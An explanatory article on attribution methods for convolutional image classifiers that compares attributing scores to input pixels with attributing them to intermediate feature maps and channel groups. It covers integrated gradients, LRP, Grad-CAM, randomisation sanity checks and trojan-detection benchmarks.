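# Attributing image classifications to intermediate feature maps and channel groups instead of input pixels

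## Convolutional networks, feature maps and attribution

An attribution method divides one output of a neural network, such as an image classifier's score for the label "Labrador retriever", among the parts of the computation that produced it. For image classifiers those parts are usually the input pixels, and the result is a saliency map, a heatmap of the image that is brightest where the pixels mattered most. The same arithmetic can instead divide the score among the intermediate results that the network computes between the pixels and the label. An explanation is then about whether the network detected something like a floppy ear at some place in the image, and how much that detection raised the score.

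The image classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* still counts them as a cornerstone of computer vision, alongside the newer vision transformers.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image enters the network as a block of numbers with a height, a width and three colour channels. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across this block. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights because it spans all three colour channels. A function called the ReLU usually follows and replaces negative results with zero.

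Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so it detects the same pattern anywhere in the image. If the pattern moves two pixels to the right, the filter's response moves with it. Birchfield (2026) shows the benefit with a small test in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written with AI assistance. He trained two networks to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image, then tested them on shapes near the corners. A network with a separate weight for every pixel got 73.3% right, while a convolutional network that also discarded position before its final decision got 100%.

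A layer runs many filters and stacks their outputs into an activation tensor, a block of numbers with height $h$, width $w$ and $c$ channels. Each entry $a_{ijk}$ is an activation, the response of filter $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The responses of one filter across all positions make up a channel, or feature map, while the responses of all filters at one position describe what the layer detected there.

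Early layers mostly detect edges and simple textures, and later layers combine these into shapes and parts of objects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) takes its examples from GoogLeNet, an image classifier with channels that seem to respond to floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. These names leave out detail, since GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that appear to differ in the ear's droopiness, length and surroundings.

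The height and width of the feature maps shrink as the network gets deeper, because pooling layers reduce each small window to one number, its maximum or average, and some convolutions move in steps of more than one position. A typical pooling layer halves the height and width, and designers usually double the number of channels in the next convolutional layer. Birchfield explains the doubling as a way to keep the total amount of information roughly constant, although a quarter of the positions with twice the channels gives half as many numbers in total. Each remaining position is then described by twice as many numbers as before. At the end of VGG-16, a widely used classifier from 2014, one step across the grid corresponds to 32 pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide has become a grid 7 cells wide.

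Each cell of that grid draws on far more than 32 pixels. The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can influence it. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves at each step. Two 3 × 3 convolutions with a stride of 1 give a receptive field 5 pixels wide. Adding a 2 × 2 pooling layer with a stride of 2 between them increases the width to 8, because each step of the second convolution then moves two pixels across the image.

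Araujo and colleagues list receptive fields of 212 pixels for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, a deeper classifier from 2015. Every position in the final layer of ResNet-50 can therefore draw on the whole of a 224-pixel image. A strong response in the left column makes it more likely that the evidence was on the left, but does not prove it. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field affect the activation through more paths than pixels at its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve and takes up only a fraction of the theoretical field. Stretching a 7 × 7 heatmap over a photograph relies on this concentration of influence near the centre.

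### Splitting the network in two

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for any function of $n$ numbers as a list of $n$ contributions, one for each number, relative to a baseline. The baseline is a second input that represents the absence of whatever the explanation is about. They compare this to how people assign blame by asking what would have happened without the supposed cause. For image networks, they suggest a black image as the baseline.

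Nothing in the definition requires the inputs to be pixels. Pick a layer, and let $A$ be everything the network computes up to and including that layer, and $F$ everything after it. The whole network is then

$$f(x) = F(A(x))$$

$F$ takes an activation tensor and returns a score, so any attribution method made for the inputs of $f$ also works on the inputs of $F$. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, make this point about integrated gradients, one of the two methods described below. The split must be at a layer that all the information passes through. In ResNets, skip connections add a block's input back onto its output, so the split has to come after the addition.

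The output is normally the raw class score, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A class's probability can change just because another class's score has changed.

### Two ways to compute the contributions

Gradient times activation is the simpler method. Writing $a = A(x)$ for the activation tensor of the image, it gives each activation the contribution

$$R_{ijk} = a_{ijk}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{ijk}}(a)$$

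The derivative is the rate at which the score changes with the activation. In a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the contributions are $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$, which is how people already read linear models. A single backward pass through the network computes all the contributions.

The weakness is that the derivative describes the function only at the input image. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the method assigns $x$ no attribution, although $x$ caused the entire change in output. This problem is usually called saturation.

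Integrated gradients avoids saturation by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a baseline tensor $b$ to the actual tensor $a$:

$$R_{ijk} = (a_{ijk} - b_{ijk})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{ijk}}\big(b + t(a-b)\big)\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. Programs approximate the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

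The contributions always add up to the change in the score. By the chain rule and then the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\sum_{i,j,k} R_{ijk} = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F\big(b + t(a-b)\big)\,dt = F(a) - F(b)$$

This property is called completeness. For a hidden layer, the usual baseline is a tensor of zeros, meaning that no detector responds, and the method divides up $F(A(x)) - F(0)$. A black image is a different baseline because biases in earlier layers can produce nonzero activations even when every pixel is zero.

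The straight line is also a choice, and it may pass through tensors that no image would produce. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) instead move the image's pixels in a straight line from a baseline and credit each hidden neuron with the part of the change in score that flows through it, which they call conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to integrated gradients in the hidden layer along the curve that the activations trace as the image changes. Conductance is also complete, with $F(A(x'))$ as the starting score for a baseline image $x'$, but it can divide the total differently from the straight-line method in the hidden layer.

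### When the cheap method is also complete

Gradient times activation equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline whenever the derivatives stay constant along the line from zero to $a$. This holds for any function that scales with its input, so that $F(\alpha a) = \alpha F(a)$ for every $\alpha \geq 0$. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, point out that convolutions, ReLUs, and max and average pooling all scale in this way, and that only the biases break the property. They trained three classifiers with and without biases and measured the difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients at the pixels. With biases, the mean relative difference was 79.0% for AlexNet, 97.8% for VGG-16 and 93.8% for ResNet-50. Without them, it was 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.0%. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose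 correct label is among the network's five best guesses, by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Those differences concern pixels, where $F$ is the whole network. Cutting the network at a later layer leaves fewer layers in $F$, and the problem can disappear at the last convolutional layer. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) consider networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolution. The score there is a weighted sum of activations plus a bias. Gradient times activation recovers every term of the weighted sum, and the bias it leaves out is $F(0)$, so the contributions are complete even though the network has biases.

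How much the choice of attribution method matters in intermediate layers depends on the network. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the neurons in a layer to their baseline values and compared the change in the score with the change predicted from the attributions. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.7 for integrated gradients along the curved path and 255.3 for the gradient times the difference from the baseline. They warn that saturation could make the errors differ more elsewhere.

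That experiment also shows a limit of completeness, which constrains only the sum of the contributions. The contributions of a subset of neurons need not match the effect of removing that subset. Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the variables could change, attributes ½ to each variable. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one seems "somewhat subjective". Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but a recent survey of the theory, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), notes that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the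 path in advance.

### Three ways to add up the block

Either method returns one contribution for each element of the activation tensor. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels has 100,352 contributions, which is too many to read, so an explanation has to add some of them together.

Summing over all channels at each position gives a heatmap, $\sum_k R_{ijk}$, of where the evidence was. Summing over all positions gives one number per channel, $\sum_{i,j} R_{ijk}$, which measures how much that channel contributed. Summing over a chosen group of channels $g$ at each position gives a group map, $\sum_{k \in g} R_{ijk}$, which shows where the group contributed, but not how much each of its channels did.

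Suppose a layer had only two positions and three channels, with these contributions to the label "Labrador retriever":

| Position | Ear channel | Snout channel | Grass channel | Sum over channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum over positions | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The spatial map has a 2 on the left and a 3 on the right, but it doesn't show that the first comes from an ear and the second mostly from a snout. The channel totals put grass at zero, although it lowered the score on the left and raised it on the right. If the ear and snout channels form one group and grass forms another, the group maps are 3 and 2 for the animal and −1 and 1 for the grass. They still add up to the spatial map, and the total is still 5, as long as every channel belongs to exactly one group. Channels within a group can still cancel out in its map, so the attribution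 depends a good deal on who or what chooses the groups.

### Which parts should an explanation use?

Researchers have given four main answers, which differ in how precisely they locate the evidence, how easily a person can interpret them, and how accurately they reflect what the network used.

- **Input pixels.** These are the network's actual inputs, and an attribution to them has the full resolution of the image.
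- **A single map from a deeper layer.** This adds the channels together into one coarse heatmap of where the network found evidence for a class, as in *Grad-CAM* (2016), which weights each channel by its average gradient.
- **Several channel groups.** Each group gets its own heatmap, so that a viewer can see what the network detected as well as where.
- **Learned directions.** These are weighted combinations of channels, fitted to data so that each stands for one idea, even when no single channel does.

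## The case for attributing to input pixels

A pixel represents the colour at one point of a photograph, whichever network processes it. Channel 200 of a layer in GoogLeNet has no counterpart in VGG-16, and retraining GoogLeNet from a different random start would produce a different channel 200. Pixel maps can therefore be compared even between classifiers that have little else in common. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) explained both neural networks and bag-of-words models, an older kind of classifier with no convolutional layers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) scores attribution methods on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using the same object outlines for all three.

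A pixel map also covers the whole calculation. Attribution to a middle layer divides the score among the outputs of $A$, the first part of the network, and leaves $A$ unexplained. If a floppy-ear channel receives a high attribution, we still don't know what in the photograph activated it, and in the last layer of ResNet-50 it could be anything in the image. Someone also has to work out that the channel detects floppy ears, and may get this wrong. A pixel map doesn't require interpreting channels, and anyone can test it by painting over the bright region and running the classifier again.

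Attributing to pixels also gives finer resolution. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 positions, while each of VGG-16's final feature maps has 49. A hairline fracture in an X-ray could disappear inside one cell of the coarser grid.

### What the axioms rule out

Defenders of pixel attribution often argue from axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every experiment they could think of had the same flaw. If deleting the highlighted pixels lowers the score, the attribution may be right, or the score may have dropped only because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels.

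The sensitivity axiom has two parts. The first requires that if an image and its baseline differ in only one input and get different scores, that input receives a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients and gradient times input fail this requirement because of saturation. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, fails it too. The second part requires an attribution of zero for any input that the function doesn't depend on. An edge detector violates this when it finds an edge in a part of the image that the network ignores.

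Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Gradients satisfy it because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever intermediate steps the network takes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replace derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule doesn't generally hold. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different attributions.

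Implementation invariance is the axiom that gives the strongest reason to prefer pixels. Two networks can compute the same function through very different hidden layers, and attributions to those layers will then differ. This is a defect if the goal is to explain the function, but it is useful to someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer.

Completeness requires attributions to add up to the change in the score, which gives their size and sign a meaning. It implies the first part of sensitivity, because if only one input changes, that input must receive the entire change in the score. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both fail this part of sensitivity. But attributions can satisfy completeness and still be misleading. Bach and colleagues describe a rule for a linear classifier that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The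 attributions add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so evidence against a class can count as evidence for it.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require linearity, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks must equal the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives ensembles of models that vote as a case where this is desirable. Only path methods satisfy linearity together with completeness, implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity. These methods add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, and integrated gradients uses a straight line.

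Sensitivity, completeness and linearity apply equally well to $F$, the part of the network after a middle layer, so they don't favour pixels. Choosing pixels also doesn't determine what number each pixel should get. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation is 1 when two explanations rank the features in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

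### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, the method that Bach and colleagues introduced, starts with the class score and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. If neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, the share that goes to its input neuron $i$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. Each neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, apart from what the biases absorb, so the pixel relevances add up to the score.

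Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3 and two inputs that contribute 4 and −1. Their shares are 4 and −1. If the contributions were 4 and −3.9 instead, they would nearly cancel, and dividing by their sum of 0.1 would give shares of 120 and −117. Small changes in the image could then cause huge changes in the map. Another version of LRP, the αβ-rule, avoids this by dividing up the positive and negative contributions separately:

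$$R_i = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ik})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ik})^-}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The superscripts select the positive part and the size of the negative part. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the shares are 6 and −3 in both cases. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, they are 3 and 0, and negative contributions drop out. The maps become cleaner, but they no longer show how nearly the positive and negative contributions cancelled.

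### Tests with random weights

The best-known evidence against pixel maps comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. In Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, they did this in 17 stages, from the class scores back towards the pixels. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot over these stages.

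Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM to get pixel-level detail. For an X-ray from a data set on children's bone age, a trained network and a random one produced virtually indistinguishable Guided Backpropagation maps. Plain gradient maps did change. Adebayo and colleagues also judged that Grad-CAM passed the test, although its maps scored about as high as Guided Backpropagation's on the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of their similarity measures.

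With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages, because both methods multiply by the pixel values, and a photograph multiplied by noise still looks like the photograph. But the signs were scrambled, and with signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A viewer who looks only at which areas are bright would miss this change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same pattern for integrated gradients, and reported that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified produces different maps when the weights are randomized.

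Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the label was unrelated to the digit. The researchers compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

Later theory explains the failures. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, studied methods that discard negative terms during backpropagation, including Guided Backpropagation and LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. They proved that in a random network with one wide hidden layer, the map is approximately the input image. They also cite work by Sixt and colleagues on deeper networks, where the positive-only rule multiplies one non-negative matrix per layer and the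 product approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix gives the same pattern, apart from its brightness, whichever class score the calculation starts from.

The outcome of the test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation can therefore find the relevant object in some settings, but a plausible map from it is poor evidence that the network learned anything.

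### Tests with implanted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested attribution methods on a problem with a known answer. They implanted faults called trojans by training networks to misclassify any image containing a certain patch. A smiley emoji, for instance, made the network label photographs as bullfrogs 95.8% of the time. A good attribution for "bullfrog" should then highlight the emoji.

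One study ran 16 ready-made methods on 100 images with trigger patches, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured the correlation between each method's attribution map and the true location of the patch. Only occlusion, a 2013 method that covers one region at a time and records the change in the score, consistently beat an edge detector. Five others, including plain gradients, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including integrated gradients, LRP and Guided Backpropagation, did not.

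The team also scored the maps by their average absolute difference from the true location, which allows a comparison with a blank map of zeros. By that measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always lost to the blank map. Losing to the blank map is less damaging than the comparison with the edge detector, because the measure favors a blank map when the patch is small. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 image, so a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. A map that marked the patch perfectly but had an average strength of 0.1 everywhere else would have a larger error, 0.09, even though the patch would be easy to see.

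The benchmark is less decisive about the choice between pixels and deeper layers. Occlusion, which performed best, also attributes to the input, though at less than full resolution because it covers whole regions. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several. They also point out that attribution can only reveal faults that appear in images the user already has, which is equally true of attribution to a middle layer.

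Pixel attributions do contain some information about trojans. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a detector from Boston University that computes gradients or integrated gradients for many networks and trains a second classifier to tell clean networks from trojaned ones. This task is easier than showing a person where the trigger is, and according to the report, the approach may not work for object detection or image segmentation.

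### Can better methods repair the maps?

Defenders reply that the noise comes from particular methods and that better ones already exist. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image, which produces a visibly more coherent map. *Playing the Network Backward* compared such methods on 565 images with a vision transformer. The share of attribution inside the object's outline was 0.411 for plain gradients, 0.517 with SmoothGrad and 0.644 for a variant of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions. In another test, which altered the highest-rated pixels first, a version of LRP designed for transformers did best, scoring 6.43 (lower is better), against 7.02 for SmoothGrad and 8.08 for plain gradients.

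Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, had already found this pattern in convolutional networks. Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did badly in the weight randomisation test, but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in tests that covered parts of the image. Binder and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the randomisation test. It compares maps using SSIM, which depends on how two maps vary together, so maps of pure noise get a nearly perfect result.

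They also argue that a good map should not change completely when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, whether trained or random. In a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed correlated after some layers were randomised, because skip connections carry information around those layers.

This is a good reason not to rank methods by the test. It is a weaker defence of maps that still resemble the originals when every layer is random, because no trained lower layers remain to preserve the resemblance. In *Playing the Network Backward*, αβ-LRP maps for the vision transformer had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after full randomisation, the highest of any method tested.

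SmoothGrad can have a similar problem. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomised its network in stages and compared maps for 40 images of apple leaves. When only the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation with the original maps was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. When the last block of features was randomised as well, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.37. The sample is small, but both methods were tested on the same random weights, so the network alone can't explain SmoothGrad's stability.

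The repairs also weaken the argument from axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance. But the attributions from smoothed integrated gradients sum to the average change in score over the noisy copies, which may differ from the change for the actual image. LRP preserves the total score, apart from the biases' contribution, but does not satisfy implementation invariance.

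*Playing the Network Backward* also suggests where the information is lost. It treats the backward calculation as a probability distribution over routes from the class score to the pixels, and compares these distributions before and after randomisation. They differed sharply as soon as the first layer was random, even where the pixel maps still looked alike. A pixel map may hide this difference because it adds up the many routes that reach the same pixel through different channels. The comparison covers only where the routes go and ignores how much weight each one carries.

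## The case for attributing to a middle layer

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Chris Olah and colleagues, made an influential argument for attributing to hidden layers. A pixel map shows whether the colour at some point in a photograph mattered for the label "Labrador retriever", while attribution to a middle layer can show whether the floppy ear that the network detected there mattered. The argument rests partly on the problems with attributing to pixels and partly on how little of the network remains after a deep layer.

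### What is wrong with pixels

A pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours. A brown pixel could belong to an ear or a sofa, and only the pattern around it shows which. A method that attributes a classification to input pixels still has to give each pixel its own score, so it divides up an effect that the pixels produced together.

Pixel values can also change without changing what an image shows. Dimming a photograph of a dog, for example, changes almost every pixel value. Integrated gradients multiplies by a pixel's difference from the baseline, so a pure black pixel always gets zero attribution when the baseline is a black image. A Labrador's black nose could therefore receive no credit even if it decided the classification.

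Pixels are also much less abstract than the classes. People can debate whether a floppy ear is a good reason to call something a Labrador, but not whether a particular shade of brown in one pixel is.

Some of these objections apply to channels too. GoogLeNet's various floppy-ear detectors presumably respond to many of the same ears, so a method has to divide credit among them. Olah and colleagues don't report how much steadier a channel's response is than a pixel's value when the lighting changes. Channels have a clearer advantage in the choice of baseline, because an activation of zero means the feature wasn't detected, whereas black is just another colour. But with a baseline of zero, an activation of zero gets no attribution, so the explanation can't include the effect of a feature's absence.

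### Giving a channel a meaning

To ask whether a floppy ear mattered, someone has to know which channel detects floppy ears. One way to find out is to run the network on a large set of photographs and look at the ones that excite each channel most. Another is feature visualisation, which synthesises an image for the channel. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the channel's response:

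$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_{i,j} a_{ijk}(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. After many steps, the image fills with whatever pattern the channel responds to. People usually constrain the image to be smooth, because otherwise fine-grained noise tends to dominate it.

Olah and colleagues prefer synthesised images to photographs for showing what a channel detects, because features in photographs often occur together. Floppy ears nearly always appear with dogs' heads, so a page of spaniel photographs may not show whether a channel detects the ear or the whole head. A synthesised image contains mainly what raises the channel's response.

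They use these images to build what they call a semantic dictionary. For any position in a photograph, it sorts the activations by size and shows each one beside its channel's synthesised image. The viewer sees pictures of an ear, a snout and fur instead of a list of channel numbers. The researchers chose pictures over words because words lose detail and some patterns have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn patterns that people have never needed to recognise.

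The dictionary is useful only if each picture accurately represents its channel. For GoogLeNet, the researchers looked at the range of photographs that excited each neuron and synthesised varied images to look for other meanings. Many neurons seemed to match a recognisable idea. Others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. If such a channel got a high attribution in a street scene, the dictionary might show the viewer a cat. The researchers chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but they didn't know why, so the approach may work less well on other networks.

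### Why depth might make attribution more reliable

Attribution can be path dependent, meaning that the division of credit changes with the path from the baseline. Suppose a score is the product of an ear activation and a snout activation, $x_1x_2$, and both rise from 0 to 1. If the ear changes first, the score stays at zero until the snout changes, so the snout gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to the ear. Integrated gradients uses a straight-line path, which gives each ½. If the score were $x_1 + x_2$, each would get 1 along any path.

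Path dependence therefore comes from interactions, and a deep layer leaves fewer operations in which activations can interact. Olah and colleagues consider attribution between adjacent layers reliable because the calculation there is essentially linear. At the last convolutional layer, path dependence disappears if the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, since $F$ is then linear and all paths give the same attributions. VGG-16 doesn't have this property because it has three fully connected layers after its convolutions, with ReLUs between them.

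Many useful layers are further from the output. One of the main examples in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses GoogLeNet's mixed4d layer, which has three more blocks of convolutions between it and the final pooling. For layers like this, the researchers support their claim only with their own experience that attribution from high-level features was "much more consistent" than attribution to the input. They suggest that interfaces could show how path-dependent each attribution is, but they don't report measuring this. Comparing attributions computed along several paths at every layer would test the claim directly.

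Moving to a hidden layer didn't remove all the noise from the researchers' maps either, because GoogLeNet's max pooling layers add noise and checkerboard patterns to the gradients. Max pooling normally sends the whole gradient back to the largest activation in each window. For the spatial maps, the researchers instead divided it among the activations in proportion to their size, then cancelled out the checkerboards. This made the maps cleaner, but they no longer use the network's true gradient.

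*Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet*, a tutorial for the popular attribution library SHAP, makes the same claim about depth, also without a measurement. Its example is odd support for the claim because it attributes to the input of VGG-16's third block, which comes before nine of the network's 13 convolutional layers and all three fully connected layers.

### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

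The case where $F$ is linear is also the origin of the best-known heatmaps from deeper layers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over its $Z$ positions. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of these averages, with a weight $w_k^c$ for each channel. Swapping the order of the sums gives

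$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} a_{ijk} = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c\,a_{ijk}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is one number for each position. These numbers form the class activation map, and they sum to the class score because the researchers set the bias to zero.

Many networks don't end this way. To use the method on VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and one linear layer, and retrain the network. Its top answer was then wrong for 33.4% of images, up from 31.2%.

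Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for retraining in *Grad-CAM*. They replaced the learned weight with the average gradient of the class score over all positions in the channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{ijk}}, \qquad L_{ij}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c\,a_{ijk}\Big)$$

This works on any network with differentiable layers after the convolutions. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues used, the formula reproduces the class activation map. Differentiating the first equation gives $\partial S_c/\partial a_{ijk} = w_k^c/Z$ at every position. Averaging over the $Z$ positions doesn't change this value, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$, and the sum inside the ReLU equals the expression in brackets above.

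Gradient times activation, summed over channels, gives the same map in this case. It differs from Grad-CAM when the gradient varies across positions, because Grad-CAM uses the average gradient, which can put credit in the wrong place.

The ReLU removes regions that count against the class, which often contain other objects. Selvaraju and colleagues measured its effect by drawing a box around the brightest region and comparing it with the object's true box. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. However, the map no longer adds up to the class score, since only the positive values remain.

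Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, built a network that does not even need to average gradients. Each of the last feature maps is assigned to one class, and a class's score is the average of its maps. The gradient of that score is therefore the same positive constant for the class's own maps and zero for all others. Averaging a class's maps across channels gives its Grad-CAM map, up to a constant factor, so a single forward pass produces the maps for all classes.

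### What a single map hides

A single map can be enough to reveal a problem with a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search, and it classified 82% of a gender-balanced test set correctly. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses, while keeping the number of images per class the same, raised the accuracy to 90%.

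But a bright patch over someone's head doesn't show whether the network used the length of the hair, the shape of the face or a surgical cap, because Grad-CAM added the channels for all of these together. The researchers learned that gender was the likely problem by also looking at the training data.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" describes a similar limit with a photograph of a cat. The heatmap marks the cat but doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over other kinds of cat. The paper's solution, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the stripes. Because Guided Grad-CAM did poorly in the tests with random weights, this is weak evidence that the network used them.

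The weight $\alpha_k^c$, which Grad-CAM already calculates, is a better source of detail. It measures how important each channel is, but Grad-CAM loses this information when it adds the channels together. Selvaraju and colleagues recovered it in a separate experiment, using a method by Bau and colleagues that names a channel after the labelled concept it matches best. When a network classified a scene as a bookstore, the most important channels had names such as "book" and "shelf", while those that counted most against the label included "sky", "road" and "car". The names sometimes omitted the reason for a classification. In one image, the Grad-CAM map correctly highlighted a door, but the door channels overlapped too little with labelled doors to receive a name.

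Unlike a heatmap, a ranking of channels doesn't show where each channel mattered. Olah and colleagues tried to make up for this by displaying a heatmap of a channel's activations when the user points at the channel. That heatmap shows where the channel responded, which isn't always where it raised the score. In the earlier example, the grass channel's heatmap would be bright on both sides, even though on the left the channel counted against the label. Separate numbers for every channel and position would overwhelm a viewer, so Olah and colleagues factorised the activations to combine the channels into a few groups.

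### Choosing a layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and position. Its channels respond to object parts and other class-specific patterns, and any fully connected layers after it lose the spatial grid. In AlexNet and VGG-16, Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse at earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps located the cat and the dog throughout the last set of blocks, but failed in earlier sets with a different resolution.

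The Grad-CAM paper attributes its poor maps from early layers to those layers' small receptive fields, which limit their channels to detecting local features. Grad-CAM's averaging may also contribute, because it gives a channel the same weight at every position. An edge channel, for example, can support a class at one position and count against it at another. Poor Grad-CAM maps from an early layer therefore don't prove that every attribution method would fail there.

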